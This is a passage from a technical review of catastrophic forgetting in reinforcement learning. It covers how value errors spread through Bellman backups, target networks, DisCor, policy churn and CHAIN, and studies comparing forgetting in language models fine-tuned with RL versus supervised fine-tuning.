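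Online-aware training avoids part of this trade-off because its objective penalises harmful effects on other states and rewards helpful ones. Tiles and elephant functions limit both kinds of effect. They also rely on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar values, which may not be true of two positions on either side of a thin wall.

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) found that, in networks trained on sequences of tasks, overlap made features more vulnerable mainly while they were new and weak. Well-established features resisted forgetting even when they shared space with others. If the same holds within a single game, well-practised play in the early rooms should be fairly safe, which would count against the Memento explanation. However, in those tasks, one part's values did not serve as targets for another.

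Another option is to change the direction of the updates. Nilaksh and colleagues found that their self-prediction objective at first made training without a replay buffer unstable, because consecutive frames are very similar. They addressed this partly with orthogonal gradient updates, and their agents learned richer features.

Even perfectly local updates would not stop Bellman backups from spreading an error. In the damaged four-state chain, each value had its own table entry, and the error still spread. Local updates would make accidental damage rarer, but a wrong value can also come from an unlucky early estimate or a room the agent has barely explored. The agent will still use that value to compute targets for the states before it.

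## How can errors be kept from spreading through the learning targets?

Some methods try to keep a wrong value from spreading by changing how the agent computes its targets or how much it trains on each one. We can see their effects in the four-state chain, where the correct values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the error begins when unrelated training lowers V(s4) to 0.5.

### Target networks delay both damage and repair

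With a target network, the damage at s4 does not affect s3 at first, because the targets come from an older copy of the network. If the agent trains on s4 before the next refresh, the reward there pulls V(s4) back to 1 and the damage never reaches another state.

Suppose the refresh comes first, so the copy contains the wrong value. The agent then makes full backups at all four states between one refresh and the next. These are its values at the end of each interval:

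| Interval | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first refresh | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 1 |
| After the second | 0.729 | 0.405 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After the third | 0.3645 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After the fourth | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent repairs s4 in the first interval, but the error still moves back one state per refresh and reaches s1 in the third. Without a target network, an agent that updates states in the order it visits them goes through the same stages, but each lasts only one episode. In the Double DQN agent studied in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), an interval lasts 120,000 frames. The estimate at s1 would be wrong for about that long, even though the agent had already corrected the error at s4.

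A target network therefore helps most against damage that the agent soon repairs. It does not stop a lasting error from spreading, and it slows the spread of useful information, because the value of a newly discovered reward moves back only one state per refresh.

### Using more rewards and fewer estimates

An n-step target, as used in TD(λ), is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ).

Suppose the agent never trains on s4, so V(s4) stays at 0.5. The earlier values then settle as follows:

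| Steps in the target | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3645 | 0.405 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.405 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3645 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

With two-step targets, the target for s3 comes directly from the final reward, and the target for s1 uses the estimate for s3. Only the target for s2 uses the damaged estimate. With four steps, every target is a full return, as in Monte Carlo learning, so the error cannot spread to the other states.

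Longer targets also reduce how much new errors can build up. If each round adds an error of up to β, using n-step targets from the policy under evaluation lowers the bound on the accumulated error from β/(1 − γ) to β/(1 − γⁿ). For γ = 0.99, going from one step to five lowers the bound from 100β to about 20β.

Using more rewards makes the target noisier. Suppose that leaving s4 gives a reward of either 2 or 0, with equal probability. The full return from s1 is then either 1.458 or 0, neither of which is close to the correct value of 0.729, so the agent has to average over many episodes. The one-step target, 0.9 × V(s2), is less noisy because V(s2) already averages over earlier episodes. In a long game, every later random reward or move adds noise to the full return.

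The rewards also depend on the policy that collected them. Some algorithms therefore cut off the sequence at the first action that the current policy would not have chosen, and bootstrap from there. Schaul and colleagues point out that this can leave very short sequences because the policy changes quickly. If two versions of a policy disagree in 10% of states, about nine actions match on average before the first mismatch. Multi-step targets often work well without this correction, perhaps because many of the mismatched actions are equally good.

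### Training on the most reliable targets

When an agent overestimates an action, it tends to try that action, which should reveal the mistake. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this "corrective feedback". It works when the target is an actual reward. With bootstrapping, the target may be as wrong as the estimate, in which case repeating the action will not correct either.

In a tree of seven states, for example, every episode passes through the root but ends at only one of the four leaves, where the agent receives its reward. The agent therefore visits the root more often than any single leaf, even though the values higher up the tree depend on those of the leaves. As a result, it trains most often on the states whose targets are the least reliable.

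Kumar and colleagues tested the idea in small environments where they could calculate the correct values. They gave the learner every possible transition and varied only the weight on each one. When the weights followed the current policy, learning could settle on wrong values, even though the network could represent the right ones. This happened less often with weights that imitated a replay buffer, but the error still sometimes rose sharply, even after the policy had become nearly optimal. For long periods, the error tended to grow at the states the policy visited most, whereas it shrank there in a comparison that used fixed, correct targets.

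This is good evidence that replay can fail even when no data are missing. It supports Fedus and colleagues' view that old experience is not enough, although it concerns errors in general, not only forgetting.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, in one family of environments with 2ᴴ states, Q-learning with either kind of data needs at least on the order of γ⁻ᴴ rounds of backups to converge, if it converges at all. The bound is exponential in H but grows slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, γ⁻ᴴ is only about 2.7, so the experiments are more persuasive than the proof.

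Their remedy, DisCor, gives more weight to transitions with reliable targets. The true errors are unknown, so a second network learns to estimate them. Its target for a state and action is

Δ(s, a) = |Q(s, a) − target| + γΔ(s', a'),

where a' is the highest-valued next action. The estimated error is thus the size of the current TD error plus the discounted error of the next estimate. Each replayed transition then receives a weight proportional to

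exp(−γΔ(s', a')/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the agent more selective. The ideal weights would also favour transitions with large Bellman errors, provided that the update would bring the value close to the correct one. The practical formula leaves this out because the agent can't know the result of an update in advance.

In the damaged chain, V(s4) differs from the reward by 0.5, so Δ(s4) = 0.5. The TD error at s3 has magnitude 0.45, so Δ(s3) = 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. With τ = 0.2, the transition out of s4 has a weight of 1, because the episode ends there and its target contains no estimate. The transition from s3 has a weight of about 0.11, and the earlier ones have weights below 0.03. The agent therefore trains mostly on s4, and the weight on s3 rises once it has corrected V(s4). Prioritised replay would sample the harmful update at s3 almost as often as the useful one at s4, because their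 TD errors are nearly the same size.

The error network overestimates the error at s3, where the value was still correct. It also learns by bootstrapping, and its estimate can only reflect the damage at s4 after the agent replays a transition from there. Until then, the transition from s3 keeps a high weight and the error spreads as usual.

Adding DisCor to SAC led to faster learning or higher final success on most of six simulated robot-arm tasks, while prioritised replay performed poorly. The improvement was larger when one agent learned ten tasks together. With DisCor, the agent's success rate was 50% higher than with ordinary SAC, and after 500,000 steps it had made progress on seven tasks, compared with three. Both agents received task labels, so missing labels do not explain the difference. DisCor also generally improved DQN in *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Asterix*. None of these experiments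 trained agents on tasks in sequence, so they do not measure how well DisCor protects old skills.

### How often does the chosen action change?

Schaul and colleagues measured how much a single update changes an agent's choices, an effect they call "policy churn". They compared a Double DQN network with its copy from one update earlier, using states from the replay buffer. Across a range of Atari games, the highest-valued action changed in about 9% of states. In R2D2, an agent with a very different design, it changed in about 6%.

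The rate at which the agent's chosen actions change surprised specialists. In a survey of more than 50 practitioners, the median estimate was that changing the chosen action in 10% of states would take 1,000 updates. A DQN agent's preferred action in an average state changes about a million times over the roughly 10 million updates of training.

Much of this churn is probably harmless. In *Pong*, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score stopped improving. Many moves in that game make little difference, for example when the ball is far away. Churn also fell with an algorithm that widens the gaps between the values of different actions.

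Bootstrapping does not seem to be the main cause of churn. The researchers trained Double DQN agents normally for 50 million frames, then continued training on data from a policy that no longer changed. Churn stayed high, and it was about as high when they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with full returns, which stop errors from passing through the targets. It fell sharply only when they froze enough of the network to make the learner linear. They therefore attribute churn mainly to noisy updates in a network where each update can affect every state through shared weights.

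Some churn can be useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more actions. In many games, Double DQN learned well even without the usual random exploratory moves. Without those moves, its performance collapsed in most games when it chose actions with the slower-changing target network. But agents probably need much less churn than they have, because a separate network for choosing actions preserved most of the benefit even when the agent updated it only about once every 1,000 training updates.

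### How churn enters later targets

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, explain how churn can affect later learning. The process is easiest to see in actor-critic methods such as SAC, which train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. The critic's target is

r + γQ(s', π(s')),

where π(s') is the actor's choice in the next state. Suppose the critic values the usual action there at 5 and another action at 2, with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward. If training on other states makes the actor switch to the worse action, the target falls from 4.5 to 1.8. The critic's estimates at s' haven't changed, but it will now learn a lower value for the earlier state.

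Churn in the critic affects the actor too, because the actor learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly. If an update on other data makes the critic overrate a bad action, the actor may shift towards that action, and the critic's next target then depends on the actor's new choice. Tang and Berseth call this loop the "chain effect". Their analysis shows how each kind of churn biases the next update, but it doesn't show that the biases must grow.

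Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of stored data at each update and penalises recent changes in the network's output on it. For a value network, the loss is

L(θₜ) + λ · average of [Q(s, a; θₜ) − Q(s, a; θₜ₋₁)]²,

where L is the ordinary loss on the training batch, θₜ₋₁ are the weights from one update earlier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar penalty for the actor measures the difference between its current and previous policies.

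CHAIN reduced churn and improved Double DQN on a set of simplified Atari games. It also improved PPO on most of the simulated robot tasks tested. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one round of training, but only on the states in the current batch, so churn can push the policy past that limit on other states. With larger PPO networks, churn rose and performance often fell, but CHAIN recovered some of the loss. With networks four times wider, it raised the final score of a simulated ant from about 3,014 to 4,917.

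### Does reducing churn help an agent remember?

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 24 sequences of tasks. Sixteen came from ProcGen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. In each game, a PPO agent trained on five levels in turn, for 2 million steps each. The researchers measured its average performance on the level it was learning at the time.

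Their method, C-CHAIN, scored highest in 14 of the 16 games. Its scores totalled 101.8, compared with 77.3 for the next-best method, 70.8 for an agent that started each level with a new network, and 55.0 for ordinary PPO. C-CHAIN also improved results on simulated robots and on a sequence of three simplified Atari games. But it learned slowly at first in a version of Mountain Car. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because reducing churn also reduced exploration.

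These scores show that the agent could still learn, not that it remembered earlier levels. C-CHAIN took both of its batches from data that the current policy had just collected, so it did not directly protect behaviour on earlier levels. Better plasticity also doesn't guarantee better memory. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that changing the activation function reduced plasticity loss but did not resolve catastrophic interference.

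The results support the link between interference and plasticity. In one ProcGen game, ordinary PPO's gradients at different states became strongly correlated, and the rank of its kernel matrix fell. C-CHAIN kept the correlations weaker and the rank high.

Tang and colleagues also tried C-CHAIN on two supervised MNIST problems. It did better than ordinary training, but not as well as methods that restrict the size of the weights or keep them close to their initial values. They suggest that churn does less harm in supervised learning because it does not feed back into later targets. This fits the argument that bootstrapping makes interference worse, but they also offer another explanation, that these simple problems have good solutions near the initial weights.

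### Old values can preserve old mistakes

CHAIN compares the network with its state one update ago. Elastic weight consolidation and similar methods instead keep the network close to a snapshot that may be much older. Using an older snapshot is riskier for a value network because the old values were estimates for an older policy.

Suppose the agent usually fails at s4 early in training, so V(s4) is 0.2 and the values before it are 0.18, 0.162 and 0.1458. A method saves these three earlier values. The agent then learns to play s4 perfectly, and V(s4) rises to 1. If the penalty for leaving the saved values counts as much as the TD loss, each value settles halfway between its saved value and its new target:

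| State | Saved value | Correct value now | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| s3 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| s2 | 0.162 | 0.81 | 0.324 |
| s1 | 0.1458 | 0.729 | 0.2187 |

The value at s3 reaches 60% of its correct level, but the value at s1 reaches only 30%, because each target includes both its own penalty and the error from the next state. With fixed labels, the saved answers would still be correct.

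A penalty that uses a recent copy avoids this permanent bias. If the agent compares V(s3) with its previous value instead of the saved 0.18, the same penalty halves each move towards the target. The value rises from 0.18 to 0.54, 0.72 and 0.81, and gradually approaches 0.9. The agent learns more slowly, but the penalty disappears when the value stops changing.

This may explain why some methods that preserve old values succeed. MeDQN compares the network with a regularly refreshed copy, IQ strengthens its penalty only as exploration declines, and *MEMENTO* distills its separate value functions only after training them.

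Preserving actions is often safer than preserving values. In the chain, continuing from s2 and s3 was the right choice before and after the agent mastered s4, although the values of those states increased fivefold. But an old policy can also become wrong. If s1 had a side door worth 0.6, the early agent would have been right to take it, because continuing was worth only 0.1458. A penalty that preserved this choice would now reduce the agent's reward.

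Tang and Berseth tested the two penalties separately on simulated robots with SAC and TD3, another actor-critic algorithm. Reducing churn in the actor often improved performance, while reducing it in the critic helped only slightly. They suggest this is because the actor directly controls what the agent does, and because the critic's target network already limits some of the effects of churn.

Their experiments with recorded data are a useful comparison because the actor cannot affect which data the agent learns from. In six maze tasks, the IQL algorithm scored about 57 on average. The actor penalty raised this to 62 and the critic penalty to 61. The critic penalty did much better here than when the actor collected the data, which fits the idea that the actor matters more in that case, although the algorithms and tasks also differed. IQL's critic never uses the actor's choices in its targets,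 so these gains can't have come from breaking the loop between the two networks.

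## Why do language models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning?

Large language models first learn general abilities from huge amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a narrower task, and this can damage the earlier abilities. Since 2025, several studies have found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does much more of this damage than reinforcement learning, even though moving targets and self-generated data both suggest that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting.

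In SFT, the model learns to reproduce answers that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Most of the studies use GRPO, which has no value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of five answers are correct and each earns 1, the average is 0.4. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, with a weight of 0.6, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.4. Some versions also rescale these weights.

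### How large is the difference?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU), or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. For SFT, they used only the correct answers from a larger Llama model.

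The table shows results for the two largest models, in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average decline on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Trained task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
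| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE is an older algorithm that uses the reward directly, without comparing it with a group average. It usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so the group comparison probably doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

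Another possible explanation is the penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Chen and colleagues removed this penalty and found about the same balance of gains and losses, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, left the penalty out of their experiments. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They tried many training settings for both reinforcement learning and SFT, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with up to 14 billion weights, started out more capable but showed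 the same trade-off under SFT.

SFT also changed the models' internal representations more than reinforcement learning did. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how each model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looked at attention heads, which move information between words. In most layers, more heads kept their original role than lost it after reinforcement learning.

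### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how much the model's answers to the new task had changed. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y)/π(y)],

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer y. The measure needs no data from older tasks.

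The researchers studied the relationship between forgetting and KL divergence in a small network that they could train hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify images of clothing and to label digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The researchers then trained it only on digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve fitted the results from both SFT and reinforcement learning, with KL divergence explaining 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

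Two further tests with the small network suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the answers used for training. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network's outputs least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results on both tasks.

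KL divergence predicted forgetting less reliably in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation was only 0.52. When they trained the smallest Llama model on MMLU, SFT on its own earlier answers produced a KL divergence of 39 and a drop of 34.6 points. SFT on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence of 48 but a smaller drop of 28.9 points. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they cannot yet explain why a large shift on a new task damages old abilities.

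### Why the model's own answers help

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two obvious ways: the model trains on its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by comparing four methods on the science task:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | a simple form of REINFORCE | GRPO |
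| Answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

Both methods that used the current model's answers preserved old abilities better and changed the model less. Using wrong answers made little difference. This is good evidence that the protection comes from on-policy data.

The mathematical argument is that on-policy training adjusts probabilities the model already has. Suppose that, for an even digit, the original digit network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. If it samples labels and learns only from the correct ones, it moves towards 20% for each even label. SFT might instead train the network to label every even digit "0". Both solutions are always correct, but KL(π ‖ π₀) is about 0.11 for the first and 1.71 for the second.

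Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for certain simple families of policies, this process leads to the correct solution closest to the original policy. Neural networks generally do not meet the proof's conditions. The proof also measures closeness with KL(π ‖ π₀), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π). In the digit experiments, however, KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well.

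Chen and colleagues give a related explanation. If π* is the ideal policy, SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer that is likely under π*. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which heavily penalises a model for giving high probability to answers that are unlikely under π*. The second objective is "mode-seeking", because the model can concentrate on one group of good answers and give little probability to others. Language models forget less under reinforcement learning even though one might expect a mode-seeking objective to cause more forgetting.

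They tested this with simple probability curves in which one peak stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only one peak, it had to move that peak to learn, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. At the same level of success on the new task, the model's overlap with the old peak fell by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under SFT. When the model started with two peaks, reinforcement learning moved the second towards the new task and left the first largely intact. SFT also drew probability away from the first, which reduced the overlap by 0.12.

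Language models probably resemble the two-peak case because they already have many abilities. But in the simulation, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from both starting peaks. An agent learning a game from random weights may have to move a long way from its early policy, so it may not have the same protection against forgetting.

Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers, even if it did so only at the start of each pass through the data. Using only correct answers from the original model was not enough, although these should have been close to what it already did. One likely reason is that repeated training on a small, fixed sample can still change a model a lot.

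A model's own answers are also useful for replay. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on eight tasks in sequence. Without replay, a Qwen model's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 13.9 points on average. Replaying original answers equal to 1% of the new data reduced this to 4.3 points, and replaying the same number of the model's own high-scoring answers reduced it to 2.3. But the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than the original ones, so the quality of the answers matters as well as their source.

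### How much depends on the training settings

Some of the reported gap may come from running SFT too aggressively. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B had forgotten the most after SFT on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's improvement on MMLU and caused essentially no forgetting.

They found a similar result when they trained Qwen on tool use. The gentler of two SFT runs scored only 1 point lower on the new task but retained 9.3 points more on older abilities, so someone choosing between them by new-task score alone would have picked the run that forgot more.

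Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate for SFT on a model's own earlier answers, but found that it reduced the gain on the new task. They did not test every combination of learning rate and batch size. This objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the best results from many settings, including several batch sizes, but an untested setting might still have narrowed the gap.

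Most of the new comparisons by Joshi and colleagues are between SFT and self-distillation, not reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model that can see a correct example guides it word by word, so the training is on-policy but uses no rewards. The two methods performed similarly on science and tool use after the researchers tuned both for learning and retention.

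Self-distillation still did better on US bar exam questions. When the researchers allowed an average loss of at most 3 points on older abilities, self-distillation improved the exam score by 18.5 points, while SFT improved it by 7.3. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but could still cause severe forgetting when the rate was too high. On-policy data therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding it.

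### Robots that learn one task after another

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They took pretrained models and trained them with GRPO on a series of simulated tasks, without storing old data or adding any special protection against forgetting.

On one set of tasks, average success rose from 57% to 81%, compared with 86% for a model trained on all the tasks together. Success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average. In the other main experiments, the average drop stayed below 2 points, and performance on old tasks sometimes improved. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 66% on the first set because it made new tasks harder to learn.

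Reinforcement learning was only part of the recipe. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

Here A and B are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights instead, average forgetting rose from 0.3 to 40.9 points. Replacing GRPO with SFT raised it to 78.7. The average success of a much smaller network with similar initial performance fell from about 67% to 13%.

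Large models may have more room to change without disturbing old abilities. In the large model, the gradients for new tasks mostly avoided the weights that mattered for earlier training, whereas in the small one they overlapped more. This is consistent with interference through shared weights, but the models also differed in architecture and pretraining, so size may not be the only cause.

Pretraining can also reduce forgetting in robots that learn by imitation, without reinforcement learning. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that two large pretrained models forgot almost nothing when they replayed 20% of the old demonstrations. When they replayed only 2%, they lost about 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models without pretraining. A large model without pretraining also forgot little with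 the 20% buffer, but it was much less successful overall.

Without replay, however, the pretrained models lost about 70 to 75 points on one set of tasks, close to the 78.7-point loss that Hu and colleagues measured after replacing GRPO with SFT. Pretraining alone therefore does not explain why their robots remembered earlier tasks without replay.

### When reinforcement learning does cause forgetting

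In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and general chat, one after the other, in both orders. The model forgot more when chat came first. Its chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0 after it was trained on mathematics. In the opposite order, its mathematics score fell only from 61.3 to 60.0.

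The first task also made the second harder to learn, which is closer to a loss of plasticity than to forgetting. Chat training after mathematics raised the chat score to only 38.3, compared with 47.9 for chat training alone. Cai and colleagues observed that mathematics training made the model's answers less varied, which may have left it with fewer alternatives to explore.

Adding a third training stage, instruction following, caused much more forgetting. The final mathematics score was 0.9 when the model trained on mathematics, then chat, then instructions, but 59.9 when chat came first and mathematics second. Some of this drop may be due to a change in how the model formatted its answers. In a separate experiment, the mathematics score fell sharply during chat training unless the earlier mathematics reward had required a strict format.

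Mixing all three domains from the start gave scores of 59.3 in mathematics and 49.3 in chat, so the model had room for both. Some interference remained, because the gradients for different domains often pointed in conflicting directions. The researchers' remedy, gradient surgery, removes the conflicting part of each gradient separately in each component of the network. If gᵢ·gⱼ is negative, it replaces gᵢ with

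gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖²)gⱼ.

This raised a Llama model's average score from 27.3 to 32.6, but Qwen's only from 44.6 to 45.0. The method requires knowing which domain each prompt comes from.

Average scores can hide losses on individual abilities. *CFA* (2026) reports severe forgetting after reinforcement learning in models that process both images and text, and standard reporting can miss it. In four text-only models, the average score on the test suites changed by less than 1 point, while the largest loss on a single benchmark was 7.2%.

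*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* describes the closest parallel to forgetting within one game. The dataset stays fixed, but the problems that contribute to learning change as the model changes. If the answers in a GRPO group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no learning signal. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it solves only some of the time.

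To isolate this effect, the researchers collected answers that had helped GRPO learn and used them for SFT. They trained one copy of the model on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. They then measured how far each model's final success rate on each problem had fallen from its best rate during training. The original order caused larger drops in all six combinations of model and task. For a Llama model learning to write programs, the average drop was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

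This is strong evidence that the order in which a changing policy generates data can cause forgetting, even when the answers stay the same. It directly supports the part of Fedus and colleagues' argument about feedback between learning and data. But the original order also produced larger gains during training, and in two of the six cases it still led to higher final accuracy.

A model can also lose the ability to relearn. On a set of arithmetic puzzles, GRPO stopped improving at 31.8% accuracy. Once the model no longer produced any correct answers to a puzzle, every answer in the group received the same reward, so training could not help it recover. Replaying earlier successes raised final accuracy to 58.6%. A game agent has a similar problem when it forgets how to reach a room and therefore stops collecting experience there.

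### Do these findings contradict the older claim?

The studies of language models and robots lack some of the conditions that should make forgetting worse in a game. The table compares their reinforcement learning experiments.

| Study | Does the input identify the task? | Bootstrapped critic? | Pretrained? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, through the prompt | No | Yes | Usually little |
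| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | Yes, through the prompt | No | Yes | Little |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, digit network | Yes, through an added number | No | Yes, on a small dataset | Less than with SFT |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes, through the instruction | No | Yes | Almost none with LoRA |
| Cai and colleagues | Usually, through the prompt | No | Yes | Sometimes severe |
| *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* | Yes, each prompt states the problem | No | Yes | Often substantial within the dataset |

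The lack of a bootstrapped critic is the most important difference. The reward comes from checking the answer or from a separate scoring model, so a mistake on one prompt cannot become the training target for another. The low forgetting in these experiments therefore does not contradict the claim that Bellman backups make forgetting worse, because the experiments did not test it. This is an inference from the studies' design, not a measured result.

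Clear prompts are a less convincing explanation because SFT and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. In the Two-Room experiment, a DQN agent forgot the first room even though its input included the room number.

The tasks are also less dependent on each other than rooms in a game, because a language model that fails a mathematics problem can still receive the next one. Most of these studies measure changes in abilities outside the new task, whereas Fedus and colleagues asked whether an agent forgets one part of a task while learning another. A model can keep its general knowledge and still forget how to solve some problems in its training set.

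Evidence from training with a learned critic would be more relevant. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained game and robot agents with PPO and SAC, which both train critics, and some agents lost earlier skills badly. But those agents had stopped reaching the situations where they needed the skills, so the critic may not have caused the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test algorithms that collect new data while learning from older policies' data, as DQN does.

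One could directly test whether bootstrapping causes forgetting by training the same language model on the same prompts with GRPO and with PPO, varying λ in TD(λ) to change how much PPO's critic bootstraps. If more bootstrapping led to more forgetting while performance on the new task stayed similar, bootstrapping would be the likely cause.
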